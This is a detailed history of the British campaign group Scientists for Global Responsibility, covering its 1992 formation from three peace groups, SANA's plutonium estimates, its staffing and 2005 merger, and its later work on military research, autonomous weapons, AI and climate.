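# Scientists for Global Responsibility: how the organisation was formed, run and funded since 1992

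## The peace groups of the 1980s and the merger of 1992

Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) is a British membership organisation of scientists, engineers and people in related professions. It campaigns on the ethics of science and technology, especially their military uses. It was formed in 1992 by the merger of three small peace groups: Psychologists for Peace (PfP), Electronics and Computing for Peace (ECP) and Scientists Against Nuclear Arms (SANA). SANA is by far the best documented of the three. Most of the published history of these groups comes from SGR or from their members, so any independent evidence is especially valuable.

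### Why professionals organised

Anderson (1991), in *Where next for CND?*, an article for the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, traced the revival of the British peace movement to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and, above all, to NATO's decision of December 1979 to station new American missiles in western Europe. The British share of the cruise missiles was to go to Greenham Common and Molesworth. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), the country's largest peace organisation, had dwindled in the 1970s. Anderson has its membership passing 100,000 within a year of the NATO decision. A retrospective in The Independent gives a slower and likelier climb, from around 4,500 in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1984. About 300,000 people came to the Hyde Park rally of October 1983, according to LSE's *What forms of peace activism took place in the UK?*

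Some scientists and doctors joined CND, but civil defence gave them a reason to organise by profession as well. Margaret Thatcher's government maintained that people could survive a nuclear attack if they took simple precautions at home, and an official booklet, *Protect and Survive*, described makeshift shelters. Philip Webber, a SANA member who later chaired SGR, wrote in a blog post, *Will the demise of the INF Treaty take us back to dangerous times?* (2019), that the government's line fed an already feverish atmosphere. Experts could also test that line, since physicists could calculate whether a home-made shelter kept out enough radiation and doctors could estimate how many burns cases a hospital could treat.

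In *Transnational Professional Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War in Britain* (2017), the historian Christoph Laucht treats expertise and professional ethics as central to explaining such groups. He notes that doctors had a direct stake because the state had given some of them a role in its civil defence planning. Health workers founded the Medical Campaign Against Nuclear Weapons in 1980, and it grew from about 1,100 members in October 1981 to some 3,500 in September 1985. Architects, engineers, psychologists and electronics workers also set up their own groups. Laucht argues that historians have largely overlooked professionals in the anti-nuclear movement. He studies the medical campaign and an atomic scientists' association of the 1940s, but there is not yet a similar study of SANA.

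### Scientists Against Nuclear Arms

In 1981 Mike Pentz, a professor of physics at the Open University, advertised in *New Scientist* a conference to found a scientific organisation against nuclear war. Over 100 people came, according to the twentieth-anniversary history by Scientists for Global Responsibility (2012). Keith Barnham, then a particle physicist at Imperial College London, recalled in *Being a radical scientist* (2018) a full hall at the Open University, with students, senior scientists, people from industry and many social scientists. Attendees filled flip charts with suggestions for working groups during the opening speeches, and the groups first met that afternoon. Pentz told the meeting to provide the tools that the peace movement needed.

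SANA's formal purpose was much the same. Its inaugural conference committed it to coordinating scientists in "assisting groups and individuals concerned with halting and reversing the nuclear arms race". This wording survives in Bodleian Libraries' *Scientists Against Nuclear Arms (SANA), 1981-1987*, a set of papers from the archive of the Nobel laureate Dorothy Hodgkin, who chaired the opening session. So from the start, SANA supplied technical material to other campaigners. A 1984 leaflet on the world after nuclear war is slight evidence that the material reached them. It bears the stamp of a local CND branch in Broughton, according to People's History Museum's *Scientists Against Nuclear Arms flyer*.

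The Labour MP Tam Dalyell wrote in his 1995 obituary of Pentz for The Independent that when university work on controlled fusion stopped in 1950, Pentz refused to continue it elsewhere because he would not help to create a hydrogen bomb. Pentz then spent a decade at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, before joining the Open University when it began. Dalyell names the biologist Steven Rose as SANA's co-founder and dates the founding to 1980. The correct year is almost certainly 1981, which is given by SGR, Barnham and a hostile source, Julian Lewis.

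SGR lists Stephen Hawking and Maurice Wilkins, a Nobel laureate for work on the structure of DNA, among the eminent scientists who supported SANA. Archives support part of this, since Wilkins kept SANA's newsletters. Churchill Archives Centre's *Peace Activists and Anti Nuclear Protestors Research Guide* (2024) also lists the radio astronomer Martin Ryle as a member of SANA. The group had some reach abroad too. A Finnish journal article, *SANA* (1983), reported that SANA hosted an international peace conference of researchers in London in September 1983, and summed up its message as a warning that a grim automatic mechanism was dragging humanity towards nuclear catastrophe. Pentz called this the "Doomsday machine", according to Dalyell's obituary of him.

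#### Checking the government's plutonium

Barnham joined the working group on links between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and his memoir is the fullest account of how any SANA group worked. The government insisted that no plutonium from Britain's civil reactors had ever gone into weapons. To test this, the group calculated from first principles how much plutonium the Magnox reactors, Britain's first generation of nuclear power stations, had produced in all. It then subtracted the amount the government admitted for the years since 1969. The remainder had to be the output of the early years, which mattered because lightly irradiated fuel yields plutonium of the purity that weapon makers want. Officially, all of that early plutonium had gone to civilian sites in the United States. If the remainder was more than those sites could hold, the official account could not be complete.

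For this the group needed data on how the reactors had run, which the government would not volunteer. The public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, from 1983 to 1985, gave the group a way to get the data, because the rules of the time required the government to give objectors any information pertinent to the inspector's remit. SANA's physicists contributed their work to CND's team at the inquiry. They did not stop Sizewell B, but one of the inspector's thirteen recommendations concerned keeping civil and military nuclear work further apart, and Barnham writes that Thatcher later narrowed the old assurance to cover only the years since 1979.

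The group published its first result in 1985. A government adviser then telephoned Barnham's head of department, Tom Kibble, to warn that some "chaps" there had "got it all wrong", unaware that Kibble was SANA's vice-chair. In 1992 the group did have to correct its work, lowering its figure for the missing plutonium after one of its members found that much more of it had ended up in waste than the official figure had shown. In 1996 the American authorities put the total they had received from Britain at 5.4 tonnes, the same as the group's revised estimate. In 2000 the Ministry of Defence reported 0.37 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium from "unidentified sites". The group's 1985 estimate of the civil reactors' early output of weapons-grade plutonium was 0.36 tonnes.

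Barnham took this as the final confirmation. He had better grounds for confidence in the arithmetic than in the inference. The ministry never named the civil reactors as the source, and Barnham and two colleagues titled their 2000 paper in *Nature* as a question, *Did civil reactors supply plutonium for weapons?* Even so, these figures are the best outside check on SANA's work, because they came from two governments that had no wish to make it look good.

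#### *London after the Bomb*

SANA's best-known publication, *London after the Bomb* (Greene, Rubin and colleagues, 1982), dealt directly with civil defence. It described the consequences of a nuclear attack on the capital, including radiation, the breakdown of law and order, shortages of food and water, the loss of power, transport and communications, and lasting damage to people and the natural environment. The five authors, including Webber, were research scientists, and Oxford University Press sold the book as a 142-page paperback for £1.95. According to Webber's later summary, they concluded that casualties in a realistic attack would be huge and that the Home Office had relied on grossly inaccurate assumptions. Scientists for Global Responsibility's own figure for sales is about 28,000 copies, which seems plausible for a cheap paperback on a widely debated subject.

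SANA members then gave talks, many of them inside nuclear bunkers, and published more books in 1983. Webber believes this work added to the political pressure that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. That may be true, but Webber gives no way to separate SANA's contribution from that of several hundred thousand marchers. Laucht, who has studied similar groups closely, calls measuring their impact "a problematic task" and does not attempt it.

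#### Science and politics

Some of SANA's critics thought scientists should stay out of the argument altogether. In December 1982 Sir Andrew Huxley, the president of the Royal Society, warned its Fellows that if they pronounced on political issues such as nuclear weapons, they would be claiming an authority they did not have. Pentz replied that in the same report Huxley had himself opposed pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. Pentz had a fair point, but he had not answered Huxley's concern. A physicist has authority on fallout and quantities of plutonium, but much less on whether deterrence works. SANA's strongest work kept to technical questions, though Pentz himself often went beyond them.

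Pentz also drew criticism for his politics. Lewis (1995), in *Obituary*, a reply to Dalyell, recalled that Pentz had stood for the Communist Party in a county council election in 1955, had sponsored the British arm of the World Peace Council, a Soviet front, and had announced SANA's purpose in the communist *Morning Star*. Lewis had campaigned against CND in the 1980s and was not neutral, but the affiliations are specific and, as Lewis says, Pentz never hid them. They are a reason to read SANA's political statements with some care, though they have no bearing on whether the plutonium calculations were correct.

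#### The two lesser-known groups

There is very little information about ECP and PfP, the other partners in the merger. Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) dates both groups to 1982 in its published family tree and says that ECP evolved from an earlier group, Electronics for Peace. SGR adds that ECP, like SANA, encouraged careers that avoided military work, and that all three groups wanted to reduce the military use of science and eliminate weapons of mass destruction. It names no founders, publications or members of ECP or PfP, and only a date and a general aim are recorded for PfP. Independent accounts of either group are hard to find, so any description of the merger is mostly about what happened to SANA.

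### The merger of 21 June 1992

The INF Treaty abolished the missiles whose arrival had started the movement. The revolutions of 1989 followed, and 1991 brought a further treaty on long-range weapons and the end of the Soviet Union. According to Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR), SANA and its sister organisations began to discuss their future in the early 1990s, and these discussions led to a proposal to merge and refocus their priorities. SGR's *A Brief History* gives two reasons: the end of the Cold War and a growing awareness of the threat of climate change.

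SANA, ECP and PfP agreed to the merger at a conference in London on 21 June 1992. Webber became chair, a post he still held in 2019. The new organisation's general aim was to promote ethical science and technology. *A Brief History* describes this aim as addressing the misuse of science and technology where it threatens human life and the wider environment. The new organisation could therefore take up almost any work by scientists and engineers, whereas SANA had existed to help stop one arms race.

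SGR's histories give the date, parties, aim and chair of the merger, but not how many people attended, how they voted, or what became of the three groups' money and membership lists. King's Collections' *Scientists Against Nuclear Arms newsletters, 1981-1990*, the catalogue entry for Wilkins's file, describes SANA as simply "renamed" in 1992. This archivist's shorthand omits ECP and PfP, but it may not be far off in practice, since the chair came from SANA and SGR's account of its own roots is largely about SANA.

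The merger's three partners did not include the British Society for Social Responsibility in Science (BSSRS), an older body that is easily mistaken for a fourth. Scientists launched BSSRS in 1969 out of opposition to university research on chemical and biological weapons, and it covered a much wider range of issues than SANA, including workplace hazards, policing and race. BSSRS and the groups that merged had people in common for years. Wilkins was the founding president of BSSRS, and both Rose and Kibble were active in it. Around the time of the merger, BSSRS members voted to dissolve it, and many then joined SGR as individuals, without any agreement between the two organisations.

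In 1991 a congress in Berlin founded the International Network of Engineers and Scientists for Global Responsibility (INES), which combined disarmament with sustainable development much as SGR would a year later. The similarity of the names is very unlikely to be a coincidence, although neither of SGR's histories mentions INES in its account of the merger. The Canadian group Science for Peace joined INES in the spring of 1992 and asked its own members for 50 dollars each towards the cost, but very few responded.

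### New priorities or falling membership?

SGR says the groups merged because the nuclear threat had receded and the environmental one had grown. A less flattering possibility is that they were running out of members and money and could no longer sustain separate organisations.

Many peace groups were in that position. In November 1991, seven months before the London conference, Anderson found that CND had a shrinking membership and a financial crisis. It had closed its magazine, cut staff at every level and lost the Glastonbury Festival, a valuable source of funds, to Greenpeace. A regional group in West Yorkshire had already closed in 1988 because of dwindling membership, according to University of Bradford's *Records of the West Yorkshire European Nuclear Disarmament Group*. The closest parallel is Architects for Peace, a sister group of SANA that joined forces with an engineers' group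 in 1991 or 1992 (the sources differ) and became part of SGR much later. University of Bradford's *Records of Architects for Peace* states that it joined the engineers "in response to falling membership". SGR also reports this merger but does not give that reason. The medical campaign also merged with an older doctors' association in 1992, forming Medact, according to Wellcome Collection's *Medact*, though the catalogue gives no motive.

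Nobody seems to have published membership figures for SANA, ECP or PfP. The closest available figure is the attendance at SANA's first conference, which was over 100. SGR says the group then "quickly grew in size" but gives no number. The only hint about funding is Barnham's mention that the Greater London Council, which Parliament abolished in 1986, had helped to fund the plutonium working group.

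In SGR's favour, a group could widen its agenda without being in decline. The medical campaign began to look beyond the effects of nuclear war in 1985, when, according to Laucht, its membership was about three times what it had been four years earlier. SGR also acted on its new interests, helping to run environmental conferences at Cambridge University from 1992. But the doctors broadened their work without merging with anyone, and SANA could have done the same. New priorities explain what SGR was set up to do better than they explain why three organisations had to become one. A shortage of people and money is the more natural explanation for the merger.

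The two explanations may be compatible, since a group whose cause is fading has good reason to look for a new one. As its membership declined, CND tried to broaden its agenda from nuclear weapons to the arms trade and the future of Europe, and Anderson suspected that the Green Party's vote in the 1989 European elections had impressed it too much. Something similar probably happened at SANA, but the evidence comes from other peace groups, not from SANA itself. The newsletters among Wilkins's papers, which run with gaps to 1990, might settle the question. SGR started its own newsletter in the year of the merger, but its *SGR Newsletters* offers only the issues from 2001 onwards.

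## The first paid director and the merger with architects and engineers

SGR had no director for its first eleven years. Its members elected a National Co-ordinating Committee, whose volunteers did most of the work, and a part-time administrator, Kate Maloney, looked after the office. One office volunteer, Jenny Nelson, a physicist who had helped with SANA's plutonium calculations in 1985, built the membership database and was treasurer until 2005, according to the twentieth-anniversary issue of the *SGR Newsletter* (2012).

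### The volunteer years, 1992-2002

Much of SGR's early effort went into conferences, which it usually organised with a partner. It helped organise four Science for the Earth conferences at Cambridge University between 1992 and 1996, on how science could help to build a better world. In 1993 it joined the trade union Manufacturing, Science and Finance to hold a large conference, "Science: Ethics and Dilemmas". SGR recalled in 2012 that speakers at these events included Stephen Hawking and the diplomat Crispin Tickell. At SGR's 1998 annual conference, Derek Burke, a government adviser, debated Mae-Wan Ho, an outspoken critic of genetic engineering. The debate led to further work, according to SGR's timeline *30 years of SGR* (2022). In 2002 Eva Novotny, who was a committee member by 2003, worked with a Belgian colleague to model how pollen from genetically modified maize disperses.

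SGR launched its website in 1995, early for such a small group. Its newsletter had reached number 28 by November 2003, or two to three issues a year. The 2001 and 2002 issues covered missile defence, genetically modified crops, nuclear terrorism and the funding of British science, according to SGR's *Publications*. SGR had no director to act as spokesman, so the committee sometimes spoke for it. The committee's statement of 22 September 2001, issued eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, is in SGR's *Other documents*.

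#### The Climate Train

The Climate Train was a much bigger undertaking. Ben Matthews, a doctoral researcher at the University of East Anglia, had almost entirely given up flying because of its emissions. When Japan offered to host the United Nations climate talks of December 1997 in Kyoto, Matthews decided to go by rail. In April 1997, as he recounts in *How the "Climate Train" came to be organised*, he emailed climate scientists and green groups, hoping to find a few travelling companions. Britta Coy of ASEED Europe, a youth environmental network in Amsterdam, had a similar but more ambitious idea, and they agreed to organise the journey together. SGR's committee endorsed the plan in May. SGR's own history dates the decision to 1996, but Matthews helped organise the journey and wrote about it soon afterwards, so 1997 is probably correct.

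SGR ended up in charge of the project more or less by default, because Coy left for a job in Munich and nobody remaining in the Amsterdam office could consistently handle grant applications and accounts. SGR was also small, but it had a settled structure and a reliable core of people. Every successful application for the project as a whole went through SGR or the Martin Ryle Trust, the charity that funds SGR's charitable work. Webber helped with the applications, Maloney ran the project's bank account from London, and a press officer, Dani Kaye, turned messages from the train into press releases. SGR also arranged official accreditation at Kyoto for most of the travellers.

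The European Commission made the project's largest grant, but it would pay no more than 30% of the cost and gave its key confirmation only two weeks before departure. Matthews and several others had to lend the project large sums to buy tickets. SGR and its partners eventually raised about $100,000, which covered the expenses, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *The Climate Train*.

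The party left in November 1997 and travelled through Berlin, Warsaw, Moscow, Novosibirsk and Beijing before taking a ferry to Japan. A teacher who planned to join it had written in Tes, the teachers' newspaper, that 40 people were going to Kyoto. *Report of the Climate Train* (Matthews and Valentine, 1998) gives the final number as 36, from 14 countries. SGR calculated that the journey caused about an eighth of the warming that flying would have. The travellers held conferences on the way, and the one in Novosibirsk led local people to set up a Siberian Scientists for Global Responsibility. At Kyoto one of the party, Michelle Valentine, told the main assembly that people in rich countries needed to change how they live.

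Channel 4 News, whose journalists had joined the train in Siberia, led with the story on the opening day of the talks. SGR believes the train attracted more publicity than any other pressure group's campaign at Kyoto, but this is hard to accept without a count of the coverage the other campaigns received. The project does show how much a committee of volunteers could do. It was SGR's main activity for two years, and it depended on a researcher whose supervisor let him spend months on work unrelated to his research contract.

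### A director, a researcher and an administrator

By 2003 SGR had more work than its volunteers could manage. In 1999 it had begun a series of guides to ethical careers, building on a SANA booklet about careers and the arms industry. The first guide came out in 2001, and members had distributed over 3,200 copies by autumn 2003, according to the November newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility (2003). Demand was high, but work on the next guides slowed that summer when one of the two editors, Vanessa Spedding, went on maternity leave. In the same issue Webber admitted that SGR could only "skim the surface" of what was happening in the arms field, and hoped new members might take on some of the monitoring.

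SGR described its response at its annual general meeting in September 2003. It now had an executive director, Stuart Parkinson, and a researcher, Chris Langley, both working half time. The administrator's post had grown from 40% to 50% of full time, bringing the total to one and a half full-time posts.

SGR created the director's post to oversee its expansion, according to its 2022 timeline. At the meeting, expansion mainly meant recruitment. The committee stressed that SGR needed more members to make the most of its growing programme of lectures, research, lobbying and press work, and gave people new leaflets to hand to colleagues. Langley had the narrower task of collecting evidence on how the Ministry of Defence and arms companies shaped research. His project on the military's influence on science and engineering had begun in earnest on 1 July.

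SGR's two anniversary histories do not record who paid for the director's post or whether anyone else applied. They also give no membership figure for 2003, so the early results of the recruitment drive cannot be measured. SGR had about 850 members after the merger of 2005, but only 562 "members and supporters" in February 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Any expansion the new post brought was in what SGR published and how often the press quoted it.

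### Stuart Parkinson's route to the job

Parkinson studied physics and electronic engineering, and his student placements in industry included projects with military applications. He wrote in the anniversary newsletter that the work seemed exciting at first, but he turned away from it because of doubts about arms exports and militarism. He then took a doctorate at Lancaster University in the mathematical modelling of climate change. This brought new conflicts, because he was campaigning on green issues while trying to be a disinterested scientist, and flying to conferences about global warming.

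His next post was at the University of Surrey, where he worked on climate and energy policy. He also reviewed material for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and advised British negotiators, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Staff and Directors*. The research centre worked closely with industry, and pressure from its large corporate partners began to bother him. He discovered SGR while he was there, and later spent a year at Friends of the Earth working on the links between environmental damage and social injustice. This account comes entirely from Parkinson or SGR, but it has been consistent over the years. *Interview with Dr Stuart Parkinson, head of scientists for global responsibility* (2014), a blog post, also traces his political views to the military work he did as a student.

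By 2003 Parkinson had served on the committee for five years, chaired it for the last two and co-edited SGR's careers guides, so SGR was appointing someone who knew it well. The job grew to include far more than management. Parkinson has written or edited most of SGR's major reports on the military and on corporate influence, and has edited its journal, *Responsible Science*, with Andrew Simms, the assistant director. He has been its usual spokesman. In the 2014 interview, he criticised the environment secretary's remarks on climate change, European spending on security research and the government's plans to commemorate the First World War. When SGR became a company, his job gave him a seat on its board.

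Parkinson was still doing all of this in his third decade in the post. In the year to February 2026 he wrote two reports on military greenhouse gas emissions, co-wrote another on the Winter Olympics, and was a main speaker at the annual conference.

### Continuity and dependence

Webber has served even longer, chairing SGR since 1992 except from 2001 to 2003, when Parkinson was chair. Webber returned as acting chair when Parkinson became director, and the members then elected him. He now shares the role with Jan Maskell, a psychologist who also runs SGR's education projects. Webber was unpaid as chair and, until 2011, also had a job running a £6 million-a-year environmental programme for Kirklees Council in West Yorkshire.

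This continuity has been useful for research on military spending, which benefits when the same person follows the figures for years. In 2012, Parkinson could measure changes in the Ministry of Defence's research budget against a baseline from Langley's 2005 report. Grant-makers also like to know who will be spending their money. The Climate Train had come to SGR because SGR had a stable group of people when its partner did not.

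SGR also clearly depended on a few people. It moved its office from Kent to an eco-village near Lancaster, where Parkinson had announced he would be living. He compiled the 2022 timeline of SGR's history, and he and Webber both contributed to the longer history of 2012, so the main sources on how well SGR was run are the people who ran it. There is also little sign of competition for places on the committee, and everyone who stood in 2003 was elected.

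Other people have done important work for SGR, including Langley on the military, Novotny on crops and Maskell in schools. A group with one and a half posts could hardly have avoided relying on a few people, and it would probably have done less if it had replaced them more often. But this reliance causes problems when one of them leaves. SGR has since advertised for a new executive director at 15 hours a week, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Vacancies*, and it will not easily find another person who can run the organisation, write its research and speak for it in that time.

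### The merger of 2005

Two years after Parkinson's appointment, SGR took in Architects and Engineers for Social Responsibility (AESR), which had a history much like its own. According to SGR's published family tree, AESR's engineering side began in 1982 as Civil Engineers for Nuclear Disarmament, dropped "Civil" from its name in the mid-1980s, and became Engineers for Social Responsibility in 1988. The engineers had moved beyond nuclear weapons, at least in name, four years before SANA did.

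The architects' group was Architects for Peace, which Kate Macintosh chaired from its foundation in 1981. It held seminars on nuclear shelters and on what defence spending cost the built environment, according to the University of Bradford, which holds its papers. Macintosh then chaired AESR from when the two groups united until 2005.

AESR's interests overlapped heavily with SGR's. It wrote position papers on energy, waste, transport and sustainable housing, and in the 1990s William Powrie, a professor of geotechnical engineering at Southampton, built a series of undergraduate lectures around these papers. Some of AESR's engineers also belonged to SGR. The two organisations had an international link too, since SANA and AESR had both been founding members of the INES network, as INES's executive secretary, Gabriele Krauskopf, mentioned in SGR's anniversary newsletter. This makes it even more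 likely that SGR took its name from the network.

#### From joint meetings to a vote

The talks grew out of a meeting in 2002, when AESR arranged for its committee to meet at Bradford University's Department of Peace Studies at the same time as SGR. The two groups met after finishing their own business. Macintosh recalled being impressed by the range of SGR's work and the expertise on its committee. Langley spoke about his research at AESR's annual meeting in 2004. Members saw the two organisations work together before they voted. In February 2005 the groups published a shared newsletter, Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Special Joint Issue with Architects and Engineers for Social Responsibility (AESR)* (2005), and on 1 March they sent the government a joint response on its climate change programme, listed in Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Climate change and energy*.

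The vote took place on 22 October 2005 at the Friends Meeting House in London. Each organisation held its annual general meeting that morning and approved the merger unanimously, as Nicholson (2005) reported in *Science, design and technology*. Patrick Nicholson, who became treasurer that day, put the attendance at around 80, while SGR's later history gives it as over 80. He called the conference the best-attended annual conference for more than ten years, so most of those held in the volunteer period must have been small. It still drew fewer people than SANA's first meeting in 1981.

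Webber remained chair and Parkinson director, while Macintosh became vice-chair. Five of the ten members of the new committee, including the secretary and treasurer, had been on SGR's committee in 2003. The merged body kept the name Scientists for Global Responsibility. To acknowledge the newcomers, those at the meetings agreed changes to the constitution, and SGR added a list of professions to its logo. Its stated aim now also included ethical design.

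In Scientists for Global Responsibility's press release *Scientists, Architects and Engineers join together to promote ethics* (2005), Webber argued that climate change, new nuclear power stations, the future of Trident and the influence of the military and big business on research all needed the combined expertise of several professions. Six days after the vote, SGR used its new membership figure in its *Letter to Margaret Beckett regarding the climate negotiations in Montreal* (2005), writing to the environment secretary on behalf of "over 800" professionals.

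#### A merger on SGR's terms

The 2005 union was formally a merger, but in practice SGR absorbed AESR. Only AESR gave up its name, and SGR's purpose hardly changed, whereas in 1992 SANA and its two partners had all given up their names and adopted a broader purpose. AESR was very probably the weaker partner, though there seems to be no separate figure for its membership. Macintosh wrote that AESR had watched SGR's strength and authority with "awe and envy", and described the merger as a bigger step than the earlier one between the architects and the engineers. Falling membership had driven the architects to merge with the engineers, but there is no comparable evidence about AESR's reasons in 2005. SGR's accounts of the 1992 merger name the chair but not the rest of the committee, so it is also impossible to tell whether AESR got better terms than SANA's partners had.

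AESR brought extensive contacts with the professional engineering and architectural societies, which SGR lacked and Webber hoped to use to distribute the careers guides. The annual conferences grew, by SGR's account, and began to cover sustainable buildings and the low-carbon economy. The organisation's finances were also more secure, because the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a grant-making foundation, had just awarded it three years' funding. Macintosh stayed on as vice-chair until 2011.

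## From nuclear weapons to military technology generally

The careers guides that Webber hoped to distribute through AESR's contacts were an early sign that SGR's interests were spreading beyond SANA's. They built on a SANA booklet, *Your Career and the Arms Industry* (1991), which discussed the ethics of military work and advised young professionals who wanted an alternative. SGR's series ran to ten publications in seven years, according to its twentieth-anniversary history. It covered the arms industry, space science, the chemicals industry and animal experiments, among other subjects. The first three briefings, published in March 2003, were about climate change, cleaner technology and animal experiments.

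By 2012 SGR had distributed over 33,000 copies. Most were downloads, but students had picked up more than 6,000 printed copies at university careers fairs. Nobody seems to have asked these readers what jobs they later took. SGR's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) describes an online careers resource launched in 2021, which starts from the United Nations' development goals and uses a questionnaire to help students identify their strengths and ethical concerns.

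### *Soldiers in the Laboratory*

In July 2003, Langley began a project on why so much scientific work is military, a question that a careers guide for people avoiding such work does little to answer. The project led to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Soldiers in the Laboratory* (2005), which the organisation launched in Parliament. Langley wanted to document the military's influence on British science and technology over the previous fifteen years, and to ask whether the government could do more for peace and the environment by spending some military research money elsewhere. He relied mainly on published literature and websites, with some interviews, as he explained in two talks titled *Soldiers in the laboratory* (2005).

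The main figures came from official statistics. In 2003-04 the Ministry of Defence spent about £2.6 billion on research and development, or 30% of the government's total. A few years earlier it had employed 12,047 of the government's 29,677 research and development staff, or 40%.

According to SGR's 2012 history, Langley told the launch that the ministry provided "over one-third" of government research funding. But the report gives 30%, as does Times Higher Education's *New report calls on UK government to divert military R&D funds* (2005), a news item from the week of the launch. The error may have come from the report's international comparison for 2000, which puts the British share at 33%, the highest in the European Union.

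Even the 30% is easy to misread, because it includes development, which is the design and testing of equipment, usually in industry. The ministry expected its non-nuclear research budget to be £463 million in 2004-05, less than a fifth of the £2.6 billion, and only about a tenth of that research budget was for novel research with no defined military need. The ministry therefore had a much larger role in engineering than in the kind of laboratory research that the report's title suggests.

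Langley also looked at who advised the government. He used a diagram adapted from one by the Campaign Against Arms Trade to show that the National Defence and Aerospace Committee had 16 members from industry, three from elsewhere and none from government. BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, had people on most of the committees in the diagram. This is good evidence that the company had access to ministers and officials, though it does not show how often they took its advice.

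The evidence on universities was thinner. In March 2003 a defence minister, Lewis Moonie, told Parliament that the ministry had placed contracts worth £591,000 directly with three universities since 1999, and that ten universities had received £2.6 million through consortia. The ministry kept no central record of the work its contractors passed on to universities, and could compile one "only at disproportionate cost". Langley reasonably complained about this secrecy, which also left him unable to say how much military money universities received.

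SGR recommended moving between a third and a half of the military research and development budget to civilian work such as renewable energy, clean water and conflict prevention. It called this a first estimate and wanted a public review to settle the amount. It also wanted the ministry to spend less than 10% as much as civilian public bodies did on new fields such as nanotechnology.

### Universities, companies and offensive weapons

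The Freedom of Information Act took full effect in January 2005, the month of the launch, and gave SGR a way to obtain unpublished information, much as the Sizewell inquiry had for SANA. Scientists for Global Responsibility (2007) used the Act for a short update on military research. *Behind Closed Doors*, SGR's 2008 study of universities, combined information requests with interviews of senior staff. It attributed the growth of military links partly to commercial pressure on universities to work with large companies.

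SGR then studied that commercial pressure separately in *Science and the Corporate Agenda* (2009), in which Langley and Parkinson examined the oil, pharmaceutical, tobacco and biotechnology industries as well as arms. SGR was now criticising powerful funders in general, with the military as one example.

*Offensive Insecurity* (2013), with Parkinson as lead author, returned to the military but focused on the purpose of its research. Parkinson used data from freedom of information requests to argue that the government favoured offensive weapons over work on the roots of conflict. He summarised the argument in a Guardian blog post, *UK military R&D is aggressive and counter-productive* (2013).

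SGR had made a similar distinction in 2005, when it measured Britain against "non-offensive defence". Under this policy, a country keeps forces that can defend it credibly but cannot attack others, so it gives up nuclear weapons and long-range aircraft, missiles and warships. But the same long-range aircraft can bomb a distant country or help defend an ally, so any figure for "offensive" research depends partly on how the researcher classifies each weapon.

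### Robots and artificial intelligence

SGR's newsletter had carried articles on military robots since 2007, according to the organisation's *AI & robotics*. SGR then included the subject in its May 2011 annual conference, which was about the neglected risks of emerging technologies. Fifty-five people heard talks on geoengineering, the social side of technological risk, and battlefield robots, the last given by Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University.

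Sharkey argued that an autonomous weapon could not tell a civilian or a wounded soldier from a combatant, or judge how much force was proportionate. It was also possible that nobody would be held responsible when it killed the wrong person, as Foxon reported in *Event Reviews*. Better technology could weaken the first objection, but the problem of responsibility would remain.

By then SGR already supported Sharkey's International Committee for Robot Arms Control. SGR later joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose *Member organisations* list includes it. In 2021-22 SGR helped publicise evidence that British universities were involved in developing such weapons. The British government opposed a ban because it would "prejudice legitimate technological advances", according to Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots*.

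SGR's only full report on artificial intelligence came out in November 2018. Simms and Parkinson (2018), in *Artificial intelligence*, covered autonomous weapons, facial recognition, driverless cars, digital assistants and job losses in 13 pages. They also connected AI to nuclear weapons, SGR's oldest concern. A president may have only minutes to decide whether a warning of nuclear attack is real, and malware that used machine learning could corrupt the information used to make that decision. They argued that isolating the computers from the internet would not be enough, because the Stuxnet virus had damaged Iranian nuclear facilities that were also isolated.

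The report included a survey of SGR's members and supporters. Of those who responded, 94% thought AI would give corporations more power over citizens, 96% wanted more regulation and 82% expected AI to make the future more dystopian. Asked about autonomous weapons, 97% saw a medium or high chance of things going "badly wrong". Simms and Parkinson called the survey an "expert sounding" but also described it as small. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of about 82 people, all already sympathetic to SGR, and several questions encouraged pessimistic answers. The survey is evidence of what SGR's supporters feared in 2018, but not of how likely those fears were to come true.

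SGR drew from the report a recommendation that 20% of all AI research and development funding should go on assessing benefits and harms. Scientists for Global Responsibility (2019) later repeated this recommendation. Simms argued in *An AI apocalypse isn't the problem* (2018), an article for *New Scientist*, that AI was more likely to entrench inequality and overconsumption than to destroy humanity. Most of SGR's other writing on AI is about war. Nine of the twelve main articles on its own list concern military robots, drones or autonomous weapons.

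### Nuclear weapons and the climate

SGR kept working on nuclear weapons throughout. Two of the four case studies in *Soldiers in the Laboratory* were about missile defence and new nuclear weapons. In a 2013 briefing, Webber used new climate modelling to assess whether Britain's weapons could cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet. He and his co-authors had described what a nuclear attack would do to London three decades earlier. SGR expanded the 2013 briefing into a longer report in 2015 to support the campaign against renewing Trident, Britain's nuclear weapons system, but Parliament voted for renewal the following year.

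According to SGR's 2022 timeline, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) used Webber's briefing to help make the case for the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, agreed in 2017. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. SGR is one of hundreds of organisations in ICAN, and its annual reports accurately describe it as "Part of the campaign awarded the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize". However, SGR is the only source for the claim that its briefing helped to bring about the treaty.

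Much of SGR's other new work was environmental. Nearly 400 people had signed its "Science oath for the climate" by early 2022, and it has recently published reports on the carbon footprint of the football World Cup and the Winter Olympics. SGR's *Affiliations and collaborations* lists eight peace and disarmament networks and at least thirteen environmental ones.

SGR's research on military greenhouse gas emissions combines the two interests. Parkinson wrote a report on the British armed forces in 2020, and one on EU militaries followed in 2021. SGR now estimates that militaries cause about 5.5% of global emissions. Its 2025-26 annual report says that the UN and the International Court of Justice have quoted the figure, but this does not mean that either checked it independently. In November 2025 Parkinson concluded that almost all official data cover only a small fraction of a military's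 carbon footprint, and that no country reports the emissions caused by fighting. If so, any global total must rely heavily on assumptions, and 5.5% is best read as a rough estimate.

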